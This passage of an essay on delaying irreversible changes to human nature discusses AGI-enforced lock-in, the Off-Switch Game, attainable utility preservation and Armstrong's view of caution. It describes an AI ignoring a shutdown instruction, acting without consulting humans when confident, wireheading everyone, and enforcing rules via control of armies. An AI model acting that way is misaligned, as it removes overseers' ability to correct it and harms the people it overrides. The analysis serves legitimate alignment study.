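Other readers thought Hanson exaggerated how unnatural a static society would be, since technology barely changed for most of human history. But those societies were static because nobody knew how to change them, whereas people in the long reflection would know how to cure ageing or settle space and would have to be stopped. One reader doubted that any authority could fund research on Alzheimer's while banning treatments that let people live past 120.

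### Who pays for the delay

During the delay, ordinary life continues, which is what the 45 opponents want. If the ratings are yearly scores, the 55 supporters lose a total of 1,100 points by their own values for each year of delay. The opponents lose nothing, and if the majority would otherwise have imposed the change, they avoid losing 2,700. A supporter could fairly object that a delay with no end date amounts to rejecting the change.

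The losses from delay are also irreversible. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be as permanent as its benefits, and Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to both. Someone who dies in agony during the reflection cannot be compensated when it ends. In Pearce's view, 10,000 years of debate would mean 10,000 more years of preventable pain for people and animals.

Stocker makes a similar point about fairness between generations by quoting the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be statues holding up a floor for others to dance on. Some 500 generations would give up benefits for descendants further from them in time than we are from the pyramid builders.

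People usually defend delay by saying that it can be corrected later, whereas a bad irreversible change cannot. This is a good argument for a short delay, but a weaker one for a delay that only a strong consensus can end, because Hanson may be right that the consensus would never come. The two sides could reduce the unfairness by setting an end date, giving volunteers access to the change in the meantime, and spending heavily on relieving suffering by means nobody disputes. They would still need to agree on what happens if they remain divided at the end date.

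### Lock-in through AI

A delay also has to prevent anyone else from making the choice. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, might fix a society's course. They call a feature of society locked in if its long-run future was once uncertain but far fewer possibilities now remain likely.

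Forethought summarises their method in four steps. A dominant government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. It gives the AGI control of the police and army, or makes all military robots obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Finally, whenever the working versions have learned and changed, someone reloads an original copy to check that they still have the same goal, as if Americans could bring back James Madison to ask what the Constitution meant. Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify how the other's machines worked.

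An AGI could use this technology to sustain the long reflection by enforcing a rule that nobody may make an irreversible change to human nature until 90 percent of people agree. This would solve Stocker's problem of groups racing ahead, but the AGI would also enforce any mistake in the rule, as the God Machine would with its permanent list.

A government can gain lasting control without planning from the start to rule forever. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then use those 20 to gain another 40. An authority created to oversee a temporary pause could do the same.

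Forethought adds that rulers who can design the next generation might not need to suppress it, because they could create citizens who sincerely endorse the regime. Much moral progress may happen today because older people die and younger ones reconsider inherited beliefs. Immortal leaders, or children whose values were chosen for them, would end that process. Forethought estimates that the range of values the future might have, measured by its expected variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is one philosopher's judgment, and nobody has a way to measure it.

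There are reasons to doubt that a change to everyone's values could be permanent. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, concedes that its author's case for societies lasting billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked a detailed technical report. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a forum post of Forethought's argument, objected that groups that fix their values will lose to groups that can still adapt. That seems right while there are competitors, but a universal change would leave none, at least on Earth.

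MacAskill told Robert Wiblin in a February 2026 interview that he prefers to aim for "viatopia", an intermediate condition from which society is likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He said society should not aim at any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) makes a case for committing to some agreements early, because countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI have a reason to share the benefits, and the winner will lose that reason once it knows it has won. In the running example, suppose supporters and opponents are equally likely to control the AI that could make the change. Each supporter expects (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 0) = +10, and each opponent expects −30. Both would do better with the compromise from the previous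 section, in which only willing people change, which supporters rate at +15 and opponents at −5.

If supporters and opponents wait to find out who controls the AI, the compromise fails, because supporters in control can get +20 by changing everyone and opponents in control can get 0 by changing nobody. Learning more helps people who share a goal, but in a dispute one side may learn that it no longer needs the other's consent.

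### An AI that asks before acting

The value of waiting can also give an AI a reason to consult people. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell model a robot that wants to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If *U* is the action's value to the human, acting is worth the expected value of *U* and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows *U*, letting them decide is worth the expected value of max(*U*, 0), because they will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when negative. This is worth at least as much as the better of the other two options.

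With the numbers from the waiting example, the robot can expect a value of 25 if it acts and 70 if it asks. It therefore has a reason to ask without needing a separate rule to respect humans.

However, the robot has less reason to ask first if it thinks the human is a poor judge. If the human gives the right answer only 60 percent of the time, asking is worth (0.42 × 100) − (0.12 × 150) = +24, slightly less than acting without asking. The robot also has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the change is good, acting is worth 97.5 and asking is worth 99, so asking is the worse choice if it causes a loss of more than 1.5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) shows that such a system may ignore an instruction to shut down if its designers made a mistake in specifying what humans might want.

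By asking a divided population, an AI would learn how people disagree but not whose wishes to follow. It could also ask whether they want to decide now or wait. If all the opponents preferred to wait, only six supporters would have to join them to make a majority. That would be useful, but the losing minority could object to this vote too.

### Penalising the loss of options

Another way to make an AI cautious is to penalise it for changing what it could do later. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli give the AI its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which may be chosen at random. The AI is not supposed to pursue the auxiliary goals, only to keep its ability to achieve them about the same. Its adjusted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is:

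*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × [sum of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|] ÷ [sum of *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)]

Here *R* is the reward for the main task, and *Qᵢ* measures how well the AI could achieve auxiliary goal *i* after an action. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the AI is. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also applies when the AI acquires a lot of new power.

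An AI might expect a reward of 25 for wireheading everyone and have two auxiliary goals, giving humans ordinary lives and growing wheat. If it did nothing, it could still achieve each goal to a level of 50. If the implants would destroy brain tissue, it could never again give anyone an ordinary life. Its level for the first goal would fall from 50 to 0, giving a penalty of λ × 50/100. With λ at 60, the penalty is 30 and the adjusted reward is 25 − 30 = −5, so the AI leaves people alone.

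Now suppose the AI could turn the implants off at any time. Its ability to give people ordinary lives might fall only from 50 to 48. The penalty is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, the adjusted reward is 23.8, and the AI wireheads everyone. The formula therefore accounts for physical irreversibility but not for the kind in which nobody wants to go back. The broader measure of people's agency described earlier might account for this, but it would require modeling what people want, which attainable utility preservation was meant to avoid.

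Turner and his colleagues first tested the method in small grid worlds, where it avoided irreversible side effects such as pushing a box into a corner. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used it in SafeLife, a larger game with patterns of living cells that an agent can easily destroy. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extended version as one of five objectives and ranks it below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth.

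In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner himself, writing as TurnTrout, listed reasons to expect little from such penalties. He noted that they probably wouldn't help an AI learn what humans value, and that it was unclear how they would help society reach a good and stable future. Competition would also tempt developers to turn the penalty down, since it takes extra computing and makes the AI less useful. In the first case above, lowering λ from 60 to 40 would change the AI's decision.

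### Armstrong on caution and human values

Stuart Armstrong argues that a powerful AI can't be cautious unless it already knows a good deal about human values. Every action changes the world irreversibly in some respect. Even buying a bag of sand slightly alters the weather and traffic, and eventually affects which couples meet and which children are born. An AI can't avoid all such effects, so it must know which ones matter.

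An AI can't judge how much a change matters to people by its physical size. Armstrong imagines an AI calculating that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would move far less mass than that. An AI that minimised physical disturbance might therefore kill everyone to correct the orbits, whereas people would much rather it left the orbits alone.

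One critic argued that a cautious AI needs some knowledge of human values, but not complete knowledge. Language models already know a lot about what people care about. An AI could act like a well-meaning personal assistant, who doesn't have a complete theory of her employer's values but knows not to sell his house without asking. If his answer would depend on how she phrased the question, she could ask how he wants it phrased. Another suggestion was to limit an AI to actions that people would widely regard as uncontroversial, a concept it might learn fairly easily.

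The experiments with attainable utility preservation count somewhat against Armstrong, since randomly chosen goals were enough to protect a simple world. But the researchers had chosen worlds where people would recognise most side effects as damage. In the real world, an AI that preserved its ability to pursue random goals would spend much of its effort protecting things nobody cares about. It could also fail to protect something people care about very much, as the wireheading example shows.

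For universal wireheading, the critic's modest kind of knowledge is probably enough, since any assistant that had read a few newspapers would know the proposal was controversial and would not carry it out unasked. It is less clear what the assistant should do about small, voluntary steps. In the same debate, a third participant asked what an AI should do if its user wanted help becoming permanently more faithful to a religion. The critic thought the AI should warn the user and then help, since it would not be terrible if a few people fixed their values. The other participant replied that this assumes a person can't be wrong about morality, which nobody should be sure of. An AI cannot be neutral here, because helping may change the user irreversibly and refusing overrules the user's wishes about their own mind.

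Caution also requires a default, which is usually to do nothing. But an AI that could end someone's agony and instead waits for permission allows irreversible harm. Armstrong is therefore right that caution depends on values, but an AI needs to know far less about values to avoid imposing a disputed change on everyone than to judge when waiting does too much harm.

### An extra year or two

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI developers to slow down, hoping to gain an "extra year or two". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Later that month, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that the US president opposed slowing down. Even a delay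 this short faces the problem Stocker described: each party fears that the others will carry on.

Two centuries is 100 times as long as two years, and MacAskill's 10,000-year debate would be 5,000 times as long as two years. One commenter on Hanson's essay pointed out that the long reflection was supposed to begin after humanity had dealt with AI, so it could not help with decisions that people will have to make within decades because of AI. Another suggested that a decades-long moratorium on the most powerful AI, kept in place until governments agreed to end it, might count as a form of reflection. It would sacrifice less than a general halt, because work on poverty and disease could continue.

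*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic about what time alone can achieve. It argues that humans lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail. If this is right, people are unlikely to settle the value of pleasure during a two-year pause.

A short delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't settle the question. In the numerical example, if two years gave people a 10 percent chance of learning whether the change was good, waiting would be worth (0.1 × 70) + (0.9 × 25) = 29.5, minus whatever was lost by waiting, compared with 25 for acting now. Waiting would be better only if that loss were less than 4.5. The benefit would be larger if people used the time to prevent any company, government or AI from making a universal change before everyone else had decided.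 Two years might be enough to agree on such a ban, test whether AI systems obey it, and decide who could lift it.
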